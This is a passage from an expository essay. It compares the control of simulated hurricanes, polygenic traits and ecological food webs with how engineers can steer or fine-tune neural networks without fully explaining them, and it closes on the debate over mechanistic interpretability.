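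Small temperature changes across a whole storm can still require a great deal of energy. For a similar experiment on Iniki, Hoffman and colleagues put the energy at about 3 percent of what US nuclear power stations produced in a year. One source they considered was a solar power station in orbit that would heat the air with microwaves. In *Controlling the Evolution of a Simulated Hurricane Through Optimal Perturbations*, Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues give such a station a nominal output of 6 gigawatts. US reactors generated about 780 billion kilowatt-hours a year at the time, so one station would need more than five months to deliver the energy that the simulation added in an instant. But they found that halving the model's grid spacing more than halved the energy, and hoped that this trend would continue at finer scales.

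Another weakness is that these experiments treated one simulation as reality, so the researchers knew exactly what the storm would do if left alone. Forecasters never know this about a real storm.

### Control without knowing the true state

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, removed that advantage. They ran Lorenz's model as a stand-in for nature and tried to keep it in one wing, using a control program that received only noisy measurements of it. The program repeated this cycle:

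1. Every eight time steps, it combined new measurements with its previous forecast to produce three equally plausible estimates of the current state, known as an ensemble.
2. It ran the model forward from each estimate.
3. If none of the three forecasts crossed to the other wing, it did nothing until the next measurements.
4. If at least one crossed, it compared that forecast with one that stayed, and used the difference between them to set the direction of a push.
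5. It applied a push of fixed size D in that direction to the "nature" run at each of the next seven steps, and then measured again.

For every combination of settings, they made 40 runs of 8,000 steps each (more than a hundred circuits) and counted a run as a success only if it stayed in one wing throughout. Success rates were very low when forecasts covered fewer than 2.5 circuits, and generally rose with longer forecasts. With forecasts of four circuits, pushes slightly larger than 0.04 worked even when the program applied them to y alone or z alone. Pushes in random directions were ineffective, and pushes of 0.02 were ineffective in most settings.

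The program's estimate of the current state was typically off by 0.32, eight times the size of a 0.04 push. The method can tolerate such an error because it never depends on a single push. When Miyoshi and Sun withheld the small pushes that had failed to prevent a crossing, control became much worse, which suggests that many small pushes add up. Withholding the pushes that followed false alarms made little difference. But when the pushes were larger than 0.2, withholding either kind improved control.

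The timing of the pushes also matters. In *Targeted adaptive chaos control of regimes and eddy strength*, Liu, Huang and Lall (2026) calculated at each step how fast small differences were growing at the system's current position, and intervened only when that rate passed a threshold. A second program then searched for the smallest sequence of pushes that would keep the system within bounds over the next ten steps. This method kept Lorenz's model in one wing for 2,000 steps, with interventions at 201 of them. When the same search was triggered by the system's position alone, it used more energy and worked less well. Knowing where the system was unstable therefore improved control, although the test used a model with only three variables.

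The control energy was below 0.03 percent of the system's energy at nearly every intervention. This percentage is the squared length of the push divided by the squared length of the state vector, so it can't be used to estimate the joules needed to control a real storm. Control was harder when the system started near the boundary between the wings. Early pushes then often exceeded 0.8, and at some moments no permitted push would have worked.

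### A more realistic storm

Sawada and colleagues extended the approach from a three-variable model to a detailed atmospheric model, in which they simulated an idealised tropical cyclone in an area 2,000 kilometres square. One simulation stood in for the real atmosphere, and the control program used 100 others to estimate the first one's state and make one-hour forecasts. They aimed to weaken the storm by raising the pressure at its centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals.

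Their program treated the target pressure as if it were a measurement taken an hour in the future. It used the 100 forecasts to calculate which differences in the current air went with a higher central pressure an hour later, and it changed the air accordingly. The researchers let it intervene only by removing water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 kilometres of the eye, once an hour for 72 hours. They also varied a threshold that limited each intervention to the places where the calculated effect was clearest.

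The storm weakened at five of the six thresholds but not at the strictest, which left the fewest places to change. The successful interventions removed vapour about 250 kilometres from the centre. With less moisture flowing in, the eyewall clouds released less heat, and the storm's warm core cooled. An intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres at any one time. Researchers who had earlier studied cooling the sea concluded that people would need to treat about 100,000 square kilometres, which they judged infeasible.

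The result is promising but far from a usable method. In the treated patches, the program removed about 0.5 grams of vapour per kilogram of air, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea there by 25 to 50 percent. Chemical films on water have cut evaporation by up to 50 percent under ideal conditions, but nobody knows how they would perform in the open ocean beneath a cyclone, and crews would have to move to a new patch every hour. The simulated measurements of wind, temperature and humidity were also far denser than real ones, taken every hour at every second grid point in each direction, with tiny errors. The simulation covered only one storm, so it gives no success rate.

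### What stands between a forecast and control

People lack equipment that can change the right part of the atmosphere by the right amount. Making the change smaller does not entirely solve this. A tiny disturbance might influence a cyclone, but *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (Sawada, 2024) points out that real equipment cannot deliver extremely small changes precisely either.

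The other obstacle is uncertainty about the present state. An early push can be small because it has longer to grow, but unmeasured disturbances grow during the same period. The hurricane scientist Kerry Emanuel called this trade-off "predictability versus energy" in Gizmodo, and said he did not know where the best compromise lay. Hoffman and colleagues add that forecasts improve only slowly as measurements get better. A thunderstorm changes in less than an hour, so observing individual storms in detail extends a forecast by about an hour at most. They suggest acting instead on the large-scale winds around a hurricane, days ahead.

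Knowledge of causes is also partly missing. Weather models simplify clouds and turbulence, and most control experiments use the same model for nature and for the controller, so they don't test the effect of errors in the model. Hoffman and colleagues list better models among the things that control would need. But they also calculated changes for Hurricane Andrew on a coarse grid with simple physics, and the changes still worked in a simulation with a grid three times finer and more realistic physics. A moderately wrong causal model may therefore be good enough, but even a better one would not provide the missing means of changing the air.

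Even finding the right push is difficult at full scale. Ohtsuka and colleagues had to run a small two-dimensional simulation nearly 4,000 times, which took four hours, to calculate how rainfall depended on each starting value. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) calls it computationally impractical to optimise the time, place and size of a push in a full atmospheric model.

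### Which obstacles a neural network shares

The two main obstacles to controlling the weather do not apply to someone who has a network's files, because they can read and overwrite every activation. A network is more like a simulated hurricane than a real one, and researchers have controlled simulated hurricanes. The failure to control real weather is therefore weak evidence that networks will be hard to control.

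The simulations give less support to the idea that control comes from explanation. Sawada and colleagues contrast their method with the older practice of using a physical understanding of storms to choose an intervention and then testing it. Their program needed an accurate model it could run, but no prior account of how cyclones work, and the researchers explained its success afterwards. If neural networks are similar, having access to a network and searching over possible changes may provide much of the control that people hope to get from understanding it.

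Like chaotic systems, language models feed their output back in as input, so a small change can grow into a large one. The choice of a token can also hide a small change completely. For example, a model might always pick the token with the highest score, with "Nur-Sultan" leading "Astana" by 0.5. A steering vector that raises the score of "Astana" by 0.3 would then leave that word of the answer unchanged. If the lead were only 0.2, the same vector would change the word, and the model would compute everything after it from a different text.

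Such changes could compound. If an edit gave each token an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, about 63 percent of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one error. But the errors may not be independent, and a model may return to the subject after a stray word, so only measurements on long outputs can show whether deviations grow or die out. An engineer who dislikes one answer can rerun the model with a different edit, but has to choose the edit in advance for questions that users haven't asked yet.

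## Genomics: known causes that are many, small and shared

Biologists can change DNA at a place they choose, whereas nobody has the equipment to change the right part of a storm. UK and US regulators have approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR–Cas9. Geneticists have linked tens of thousands of DNA variants to human traits and diseases, but they can do little with most of these findings. A typical trait has thousands of genetic causes. Nearly all of them have tiny effects, and many affect other traits.

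### How geneticists find the variants

At millions of positions in the genome, people differ by a single letter of DNA. Geneticists call such a position a single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP) and the alternative letters alleles. A person has two copies of most of the genome, one from each parent, and so carries zero, one or two copies of any given allele. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) measures a trait in a large number of people and tests each SNP separately for a link with it, usually by regression, as Brandes, Weissbrod and Linial (2022), in *Open problems in human trait genetics*, explain. For height, the equation has the form

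height = a + bx + (age, sex, ancestry and so on) + error,

where x is the number of copies of one allele and b is the average difference in height that goes with each copy. A GWAS amounts to about a million independent tests. With the usual 5 percent threshold, some 50,000 of them would give a positive result by chance, so researchers require a probability below 0.05 divided by a million, or 5 × 10⁻⁸.

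Even when a link passes this test, the allele may not be its cause. If two populations differ in both their alleles and their diets, an allele that is more common in the better-fed population will be associated with greater height even if it has no effect. Researchers adjust for ancestry to remove such links, but Brandes and colleagues warn that some may remain in very large samples. They recommend more studies of families, because a parent with two different alleles passes one of them to each child at random, much as Woodward's random number generator set the barometer readings.

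However, parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so a child who inherits an allele usually inherits its neighbours too. This pattern is called linkage disequilibrium. It means that a SNP with no effect on height can still predict height if it lies near one that has an effect, but editing it would not change height. Geneticists have statistical methods for finding the causal variant within a region, but *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) reports that they still know very few causal variants for common diseases with certainty.

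Someone who has found the causal variant may still not know which gene it acts on. Most variants behind common traits lie outside the DNA that encodes proteins, and they probably affect how much of some protein a cell makes. The gene they affect is not always the nearest one. For example, *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* (Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues, 2024) reports that variants within the gene *FTO* are associated with obesity but influence a different gene, *IRX3*.

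### Thousands of causes of height

Height is polygenic, meaning it depends on many variants. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (2022) identifies 12,111 SNPs independently associated with height, using data from 5.4 million people. They lie in segments that cover about 21 percent of the genome. Together they account for 40 percent of the variance in height among people of European ancestry, but only 10 to 20 percent among people of other ancestries. The effects seem to be similar across ancestries. Predictions probably get worse because allele frequencies differ between populations, and because a SNP that marks a nearby cause well in one population may mark it poorly in another.

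A common allele typically changes height by a millimetre or less, according to Visscher and colleagues. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, estimate that more than 100,000 SNPs have some causal effect on height, and that the median SNP in the genome is associated with a difference of 0.14 millimetres. Even if every change worked as predicted, making someone five centimetres taller would take 50 changes at one millimetre each, or more than 350 at 0.14 millimetres each.

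The SNPs in the height map cluster near genes in which mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth, and 25 of them lie close together near one such gene, *ACAN*. The study also found that researchers need fewer participants to detect the relevant biological pathways than to identify the causal genes and variants. Geneticists can therefore know which processes affect height before they know which variants to change.

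### Core genes and peripheral genes

Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model to explain why so many genes affect a single trait. In this model, a modest number of core genes affect the trait directly. But genes regulate one another through networks so densely connected that any gene active in the relevant tissue is probably only a few steps from a core gene. A variant that alters one of the other genes, called peripheral genes, therefore slightly changes the core genes' activity, which slightly changes the trait.

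Peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more, so their small effects can add up to most of the inherited variation. For example, if a variant near a core gene has five times the effect of a variant near a peripheral gene, each core gene contributes 25 times as much variance, because variance depends on the square of the effect. With 100 peripheral genes for every core gene, the peripheral genes would still contribute four times as much in total.

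The model also predicts widespread pleiotropy, in which one variant affects several traits. Traits that depend on the same tissue also depend on its regulatory network, so a variant that alters the liver's network could weakly affect every trait that involves the liver. This makes control harder, because an edit intended for one trait will change others. Some variants protect against one disease and raise the risk of another. However, *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects* (2026) argues that gene networks are partly modular, which confines pleiotropy to particular pathways.

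*GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues, 2021) tested part of the model in about 300,000 people in Britain, using three traits whose biology was already well understood: the blood levels of urate, testosterone and the growth-related protein IGF-1. Of the ten genes known to help the kidneys move urate between blood and urine, eight lay near variants strongly associated with urate levels. Yet apart from one variant with a large effect on urate, the leading pathways accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation that SNPs explain. Most of the rest came from a background of around 10,000 variants per trait.

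These results support the claim that core genes exist and explain little of the variation, but Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues did not test whether the other variants act through regulatory networks. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* (2025) reports evidence that peripheral genes jointly regulate core genes, but does not estimate the size of the effects. Subirana-Granés and colleagues also note critics' objection that the model provides no clear way to identify peripheral genes or measure their contribution.

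### Why a gene that explains little can still offer control

The geneticist Peter Visscher thought the omnigenic model had caused an unnecessary fuss. In an interview, *Challenges in understanding common disease* (Visscher, 2017), he said his field had known for years that common diseases are polygenic and pleiotropic. He added that this does not rule out effective treatment. Cholesterol levels and cardiovascular disease are both polygenic and pleiotropic, but statins lower cholesterol and reduce the risk of cardiovascular disease.

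Statins block an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol. How well they work is a separate matter from how much the enzyme's gene contributes to differences in cholesterol between people. The share of a trait's variance that a single SNP explains is roughly

2p(1 − p)b² / V,

where p is the frequency of the allele, b is the effect of each copy and V is the trait's total variance. The result depends on how common the allele is and what it does naturally, but not on what a drug could do to the gene's product. Imagine an allele with a frequency of one half that slightly weakens the enzyme and lowers cholesterol by 0.03 standard deviations per copy. It would explain only 0.045 percent of the variance. A drug with 30 times the effect of one copy would still lower cholesterol by 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large change.

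If everyone had the same version of the gene, it would explain none of the variance in the trait, however well the drug worked. The variance a gene explains therefore doesn't measure how much the trait can be changed by acting on that gene. Natural selection makes cases like this more likely because it tends to remove variants with large effects, including those in the genes that matter most to a trait.

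Patients with sickle cell disease have a faulty adult form of haemoglobin, and they benefit from making more of the fetal form, which the body mostly stops producing after birth. A GWAS had linked a common allele to a small difference in fetal haemoglobin. Researchers achieved a much larger increase by editing patients' cells to target a transcription factor, a protein that regulates other genes, at the same place in the genome. Visscher and colleagues point out that this strategy takes more biological knowledge than finding the causal variant, since researchers also have to know which gene the variant acts on. Understanding the mechanism gave researchers more control than copying the natural variant would have.

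### Editing several variants at once

If each variant has a small effect, another option is to edit several. Visscher and colleagues modelled the effect of replacing harmful alleles with protective ones at up to ten places in an embryo's genome. In their model, changing the *APOE* gene's high-risk ε4 variant to its protective ε2 variant reduced the lifetime prevalence of Alzheimer's disease from an assumed 5 percent to 2.9 percent among people with edited genomes, and ten edits reduced it to less than 0.6 percent. With ten edits, the prevalence of type 2 diabetes fell from 10 to 0.2 percent and that of schizophrenia from 1 to 0.1 percent, but that of major depression fell only from 15 to 9 percent.

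These reductions are large partly because of how risk adds up. In a standard model of common disease, each person has an underlying liability, which follows a bell curve in the population, and people above a threshold become ill. If 10 percent of people get a disease, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Edits that lower the average liability by 1.6 standard deviations widen that gap to 2.88, and only 0.2 percent of people with those edits would then become ill.

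Ten edits can have such a large effect on liability to diabetes or coronary artery disease because some strongly protective alleles are rare. A rare allele explains little of the variance, since p(1 − p) is close to zero, but almost everyone lacks it and could in theory benefit from it. As with statins, intervention can have a larger effect than the natural variation suggests.

Visscher and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that the variants identified by GWAS are causal. For coronary artery disease, ten edits reduced the predicted prevalence about 32-fold if all ten variants were causal, and 9.5-fold if the two with the largest expected effects were only markers. A mistaken edit might also do harm, because a variant that does not affect the target disease could still affect something else.

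The predictions also assume that the variants' effects add together. Most genetic variation seems to work this way, but there is almost no direct evidence about the combinations the predictions cover. Visscher and colleagues estimate that one person in two billion carries ten protective alleles against Alzheimer's disease, or about four people alive today. Nobody knows how such a combination would affect development before birth. Visscher and colleagues also modelled traits for which values near the average are healthiest, and found that large changes could substantially reduce survival and fertility.

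A critical response in the same issue of *Nature*, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025) by Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell, argued that the technology involves considerable risk and uncertain benefits. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, oppose any use of heritable editing for at least ten years. They argue that it meets no medical need, has not been proven safe and raises unresolved ethical problems. One risk they mention is mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the edit. The Hastings Center's *Off Target* reports that earlier attempts to use CRISPR–Cas9 in human embryos often damaged chromosomes or changed DNA in the wrong place.

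Visscher and colleagues accept many of these practical points. They call heritable polygenic editing speculative and think that editing tens or hundreds of causal variants might become technically possible in about 30 years. Their calculations are good evidence that many small causes could together provide a lot of control, but they don't show that anyone has that control now. No one can yet estimate the side effects well enough to say how much useful control the edits would give.

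### When other genes compensate

An edit can also change the right gene and still have little effect. In genetic compensation, an organism responds to the loss of a gene by making more of the products of other genes with similar functions.

A well-known case involves *egfl7*, a gene that helps blood vessels form in zebrafish. When researchers temporarily blocked its product in normal embryos, the vessels developed badly. But most fish with a mutation that disabled the gene developed normally, and they made more of some related proteins. The blocking treatment harmed the mutants less than normal fish, so toxicity alone could not explain the damage.

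Compensation limits what anyone can conclude from disabling a gene. If nothing happens, the gene may still have an important role in normal animals. Compensation can also make temporary and permanent interventions on the same gene have different results, so predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing how the rest of the organism will respond.

### How a network's weights compare

A neural network also has many weights, and many of them contribute to several behaviours, so changing one can have side effects, as editing a pleiotropic gene can.

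However, the large number of weights is much less of an obstacle to control. Fine-tuning can change all of them at once, so it does not matter much if each change has a tiny effect. Researchers can also change one weight and leave its neighbours alone, whereas a GWAS has to rely on the combinations of alleles that people happen to inherit. They can test an edited model on thousands of questions within minutes, while someone who edited an embryo to prevent Alzheimer's disease would wait decades to find out whether it had worked.

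A trained network does not adjust its weights when someone disables a component, although later components can sometimes compensate for the loss during a single run. A behaviour that depends on thousands of small contributions may be harder to explain than to change, because a short description may not capture them all, while a gradient can still show how to adjust each one.

The statin argument applies to networks too. A component whose activation hardly varies from one prompt to the next will explain little of the variation in a model's answers, but pushing it well outside its usual range might have a large effect, which researchers can test.

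## Ecology: interventions whose indirect effects reverse the result

Ecologists often don't know whether removing one species will increase or decrease the population of another, whereas a geneticist who edits a causal variant usually knows at least whether the trait should go up or down. For example, a fishery manager may be sure that seals eat a valuable fish but not know whether killing seals would increase its numbers, because seals also eat the fish's competitors and its other predators.

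The manager in this case knows the structure of the food web, meaning which species affect one another and whether each effect is helpful or harmful, but not how strong the effects are. A causal graph with only arrows and plus or minus signs also leaves out strength. Berlow, Neutel and colleagues (2004), in *Interaction strengths in food webs*, illustrate the difference between structure and strength with keystone predation, in which a predator feeds heavily on a species that would otherwise crowd out its competitors. Finding such a predator requires knowing both how the species are linked and which links are strong.

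A press perturbation is a sustained addition or removal, such as an annual cull. Ecologists want to know where each species' population will settle if the perturbation continues.

### One predator and two competing prey

Suppose a predator C eats two prey species, A and B, which also compete with each other. If managers hold the predator at a fixed level, the prey settle at

A = rA − βB − aC

B = rB − αA − cC

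Here rA and rB are the levels each prey would reach alone, α and β measure how much the prey harm each other, and a and c measure how much the predator harms A and B. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that B changes with C at the rate

(αa − c) / (1 − αβ).

The predator harms B directly by eating it (c in the formula) and helps B indirectly by eating its competitor (αa). If α and β are both 0.5, c is 0.3 and a is 1, the rate is about +0.27, so cutting the predator by 10 units lowers B by about 2.7. If a is 0.5 instead, the rate is about −0.07, and the same cut raises B by about 0.7. The sign changes at a = 0.6.

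An ecologist who misjudges a by a factor of two could therefore recommend a cull that harms the species it was meant to protect. Two ecologists could also draw the same food web, with the same arrows and signs, and give opposite advice. Both would still predict that A increases after a cull.

Early monitoring could make things worse. When the cull begins, B grows faster at once because fewer predators are eating it, but A needs time to multiply and crowd B out. With a equal to 1, B would rise before it fell, and a manager who counted it too early would report a success. *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions* (Attayde and Hansson, 2001) cites a rule of thumb that such experiments should last at least twice the generation time of the longest-lived prey.

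### Adding up all the paths

The same calculation works for any number of species, as long as the changes are small enough for the effects to be roughly proportional to them. Zelnik, Galiana and colleagues (2024), in *How collectively integrated are ecological communities?*, put the direct effects into a matrix M, whose entries give the effect of each species on each other species relative to how strongly the affected species limits itself. If K lists the levels that the species would reach alone and N their actual levels, then N = K + MN. Solving for N gives

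N = (I − M)⁻¹K = K + MK + M²K + M³K + …,

where I is the identity matrix. The term with M covers direct effects, the term with M² covers effects through one intermediate species, and so on. The inverse matrix adds up every path, including those that go round in circles.

In the example, the predator's direct effect on B is −0.3 and its effect through A is +0.5 when a is 1, for a sum of +0.2. The prey also affect each other, and each round trip between them multiplies the effect by αβ, or 0.25. Adding up all the round trips multiplies the +0.2 by 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …, or 1.33, which gives the earlier result of +0.27.

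This sum is finite only if effects shrink as paths get longer. Zelnik and colleagues measure this with the largest absolute eigenvalue of M, which they call collectivity. It is roughly the factor by which effects are multiplied with each extra step. When collectivity is one or more, listing the most important paths can't explain a response, because arbitrarily long paths matter too. The community may still be stable, and the inverse still gives the right answer. In 5,000 simulated communities, the early response to a disturbance predicted the eventual response less well as collectivity rose. Hierarchical food webs, in which effects run mostly one way, have lower collectivity.

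Even in a food web with only a few species, a small error in one coefficient can reverse a predicted response. In *Exact probabilities for the indeterminacy of complex networks*, Koslicki and Novak (2018) study four species in which the top predator eats both of the two species below it, one of which also eats the other. When they changed the coefficient for the predator's benefit from eating the lower of those two species from 0.045 to 0.005, two of the 16 predicted responses changed sign. A sustained boost to the species just below the top predator slightly reduces the predator's population at the first value but increases it at the second.

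### Yodzis's simulations

In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis asked how often this kind of uncertainty would matter in models of real food webs. He kept the structure of each web fixed and drew the interaction strengths at random from plausible ranges, since ecologists knew them only to about an order of magnitude. For each set of strengths, he inverted the matrix to find which species rose and which fell. If a species moved in the same direction in nearly all the sets, the structure and rough strengths were enough to predict that direction.

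According to Attayde and Hansson, the long-term outcomes in Yodzis's models were highly indeterminate, both in whether a species increased or decreased and in which species changed the most. Holmes and Kareiva, in *Can we use single-species measurements to anticipate community consequences of environmental contaminants?*, add that raising a species' death rate in his models did not always reduce its population. Yodzis later found similarly counterintuitive responses when he studied how seal harvests affect a fishery in the Benguela ecosystem, off south-western Africa.

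The two-prey example suggests why. Suppose an ecologist knows every coefficient exactly except a, which could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2, uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale. There is then about a 48 percent chance that a is below 0.6, so predicting the effect of a cull on B is hardly better than tossing a coin.

A small experiment is consistent with these model results. Attayde and Hansson set up eight enclosures in a lake, added three perch to each of four, and followed the plankton for 28 days. They counted an effect as positive or negative only if their simulations gave it that sign with a probability of at least 90 percent. Most effects of the fish on the plankton did not meet this threshold. More did when they grouped the plankton into broader categories, and when they used the whole 28 days instead of the first 14. For instance, the perch clearly increased the growth of phytoplankton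 as a whole, even though their effect on many individual kinds was uncertain.

### When the direction is predictable

In some communities, ecologists can predict the direction of every response without measuring how strongly the species affect one another. Koslicki and Novak prove that in a simple food chain, where each species eats only the one below, the signs of all the responses depend only on the signs of the direct effects. Giordano and Altafini (2017), in *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks*, show the same for communities in which every feedback loop between species is positive, such as plants and pollinators that only benefit one another. Communities with predators don't meet this condition, because a predator harms its prey while the prey benefits the predator.

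*On the History of Ecosystem Dynamical Modeling* describes loop analysis, a method from 1920s economics that ecologists adapted to predict responses from the signs of interactions alone. In the example, it can't be used to predict whether C's net effect on B is positive or negative, because one path from C to B is positive and the other is negative. In *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011) found that even poor estimates of interaction strengths gave more certain predictions, on average, than signs alone.

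The precision an estimate needs depends on the decision. Giordano and Altafini provide a test for coefficients with known limits that calculates the response at every combination of the extreme values. If a lies between 0.7 and 1 in the example, both extremes give a positive rate, so a manager who doesn't know a exactly can still be sure that a cull would lower B.

*How to predict community responses to perturbations* (Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues, 2013) shows that ecologists also don't need to measure every link equally well. In *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, Iles and Novak (2016) simulated food webs in which body size determined how much each species ate and how fast it grew. In earlier simulations with arbitrary link strengths, the accuracy of predictions fell to 50 percent, the same as a coin toss, as errors grew. When body size was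 included, accuracy stayed above 50 percent and increased with the share of species linked by feeding. In large, densely connected webs, correctly measuring only the strongest 5 percent of links improved predictions considerably.

This is because most links in these webs were very weak. The strength of an indirect effect is the product of the strengths of the links along its path, so three links of strength 0.1 give an effect of 0.001, and a strong direct link will usually outweigh it. This may explain why the effect of sea otters on kelp keeps the same direction along a long stretch of coast despite large differences in the surrounding species. But Iles and Novak found that predictions for large, sparsely connected webs were still only slightly better than chance, and real food webs seem to become sparser as they get larger.

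In *Linear response in generalized Lotka-Volterra systems with a finite number of species*, Katayama and Ito (2026) derive limits on how stable a community can be and how fast it can oscillate. These limits hold for any particular community and do not assume that its links are random. For marine food webs, they remained informative where predictions from random-matrix theory failed. However, a manager would need to know more than these limits before culling a predator.

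### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

In the nineteenth century, sealers brought cats and rabbits to Macquarie Island, between Tasmania and Antarctica. The rabbits stripped the vegetation, so in 1978 the Australian authorities began releasing the myxoma virus. Rabbit numbers fell from about 130,000 to under 20,000 in the 1980s. The cats then ate more of the native seabirds. Managers began a programme to remove the cats in 1985 and killed the last one in 2000.

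By 2006 there were again about 130,000 rabbits. In 2009 the ecologist Dana Bergstrom and colleagues used satellite images to estimate that vegetation had changed across nearly 40 percent of the island, and they blamed the removal of the cats. The managers had known that cats ate rabbits, but had expected the virus to keep rabbit numbers down without them. John Dowding and colleagues replied that cats had never controlled the rabbits to that extent, and that the virus's declining effectiveness explained more of the increase. Both groups accept that the two causes contributed, but disagree about how much each did.

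The next intervention succeeded. The managers targeted rabbits, rats and mice together, using a second rabbit virus, poisoned bait dropped from helicopters, and hunters with dogs. It cost about 25 million Australian dollars, and in 2014 they declared the island free of all three species. The poison also killed more than 2,000 birds. The managers were uncertain how strongly the species affected one another, so they chose an intervention whose result depended less on this. For example, removing all three meant that nobody had to predict whether mice would multiply once the rats had gone.

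### Do ecologists need mechanisms?

Philosophers disagree about whether Woodward's account of explanation is enough for ecology. *Ecological Explanation between Manipulation and Mechanism Description* (Pâslaru 2009) examines a case in which ecologists met Woodward's conditions, and argues that those conditions leave out part of what the ecologists found explanatory. According to Pâslaru, ecologists also look for causal relationships that are insensitive to background conditions, like Ross's stable causes, and describe the mechanism at work. In the example, the predator's effect on A is fairly insensitive, while its effect on B is not. A manager has good reason to prefer the first kind of effect, even though both are equally real.

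Other philosophers doubt that ecological explanations usually describe mechanisms. Poliseli, in *Causality and interdisciplinarity in the philosophy of science in practice*, discusses Jani Raerinne's view that causal explanations in ecology tend to be generalisations that are invariant in Woodward's sense but whose underlying mechanisms are still undiscovered. John Matthewson and Brett Calcott object that a mechanism, as usually understood, has distinct parts in definite places, whereas the parts in population models are often neither distinct nor local.

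Poliseli herself thinks ecologists can use mechanistic explanations if they adapt them. She and an ecologist spent four years building a model of how bees pollinate crops in Brazil, with causes at the scales of region, landscape, habitat patch and flower. They could not separate some parts and activities, so they modelled these as single units. She argues that ecologists divide a system according to where they could usefully intervene. If so, the link between explanation and control is partly a matter of choice, as in Ross's account of how biologists select causes. An explanation made for one purpose may then be a poor guide to a different intervention.

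### Exact coefficients and simplified descriptions

Researchers can read a neural network's weights exactly, so they don't have the ecologist's problem with data. Within a single run of a transformer, effects also pass only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of paths to sum over is always finite.

The uncertainty returns when researchers replace the network with a description short enough to understand. Suppose a circuit diagram shows an attention head that raises the score of "Astana" directly and also feeds a later block that lowers it. If strengthening the head adds 0.3 by the first route and subtracts 0.5 by the second, the score falls by 0.2. Researchers can't predict this drop from a diagram that shows only the connections and their signs.

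Leaving parts out of a model can distort it more than leaving out numbers. In *The hidden complexity of simple models*, Taylor discusses a 1969 experiment in which four kinds of protozoa competed for bacteria. A model of the protozoa alone fitted their population sizes fairly well, but it represented three of the six pairs as predator and prey. This happened because the model's links between the protozoa also included the influence of the missing bacteria.

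Taylor then built an artificial community of five animal and three plant species, so that he knew all the true links, and fitted a model to the animals alone. The model closely reproduced how the animals' numbers changed, but it made the top consumer the prey of species below it. Yet it correctly predicted the direction of the animals' responses to press perturbations in 22 of 25 cases. A model with only the true links among the five animals got even the community's stability wrong. Like a parasite feature, a simplified circuit could be useful for control and still be wrong about the causes. Taylor also found that the fitted links changed with the animals' starting numbers, so such a circuit may fail on inputs unlike those researchers used to find it.

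## The view that networks can be changed without being explained

Companies turn a newly trained language model into a useful assistant mainly through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompting. In each case someone specifies a result, tries changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to it. Nobody has to know how the model produces its answers before or after the change. The programs that weakened simulated cyclones worked in much the same way.

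### Why a gradient needs no explanation

A network with only two weights might output their product, w₁w₂. If w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 3, the output is 6. If an engineer wants 7 and uses the squared error as the loss, the loss is 1. Its derivative is −6 with respect to w₁ and −4 with respect to w₂. Subtracting a hundredth of each derivative from its weight gives 2.06 and 3.04. The output rises to about 6.26 and the loss falls to about 0.54.

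The same procedure works for billions of weights. For small changes,

L(w + Δw) ≈ L(w) + g₁Δw₁ + g₂Δw₂ + …,

where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss L with respect to weight i. If each change is Δwᵢ = −ηgᵢ, with η a small positive number, each term becomes −ηgᵢ², which is never positive. Every weight's change therefore helps or does nothing, to a first approximation, whatever that weight does in the network. The computer calculates the derivatives in the same way for a weight that helps to recall capitals and one that helps to close brackets.

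Fine-tuning therefore uses causal information, but no description that a person can understand. The online post *principles for picking practical interpretability projects* makes the same distinction, counting a technique as interpretability only if it relies on human understanding of a model's internal computation. This excludes a probe used purely as a black-box classifier.

Reinforcement learning needs even less, because nobody has to supply the right answer. The model writes many answers, and a person or a program gives each answer y a reward R(y). If p(y) is the probability that the model gives to y, the gradient of the average reward is the average of

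R(y) ∇log p(y)

over the model's own answers. Suppose 20 of 100 answers say "Astana" and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. Training then makes those 20 more likely, and the person giving the rewards needs no idea how the network works. But if the model never says "Astana", every reward is zero and training has nothing to go on.

Prompting does not even require access to the weights. The engineer can try several wordings and keep the best.

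### The argument from complexity

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes the opposite hope, that researchers will find the circuits responsible for dishonesty or bias and redesign them. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reply that this treats a network like clockwork. They regard a network as a complex system, whose behaviour emerges from weak, nonlinear connections among a huge number of parts. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for example, do not trace every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

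Part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is that any explanation a person can hold in mind is far shorter than the model it describes. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, whereas such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If so short a description captured what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A simplified description would also leave out unusual cases, where Hendrycks and Hiscott think many of the risks lie.

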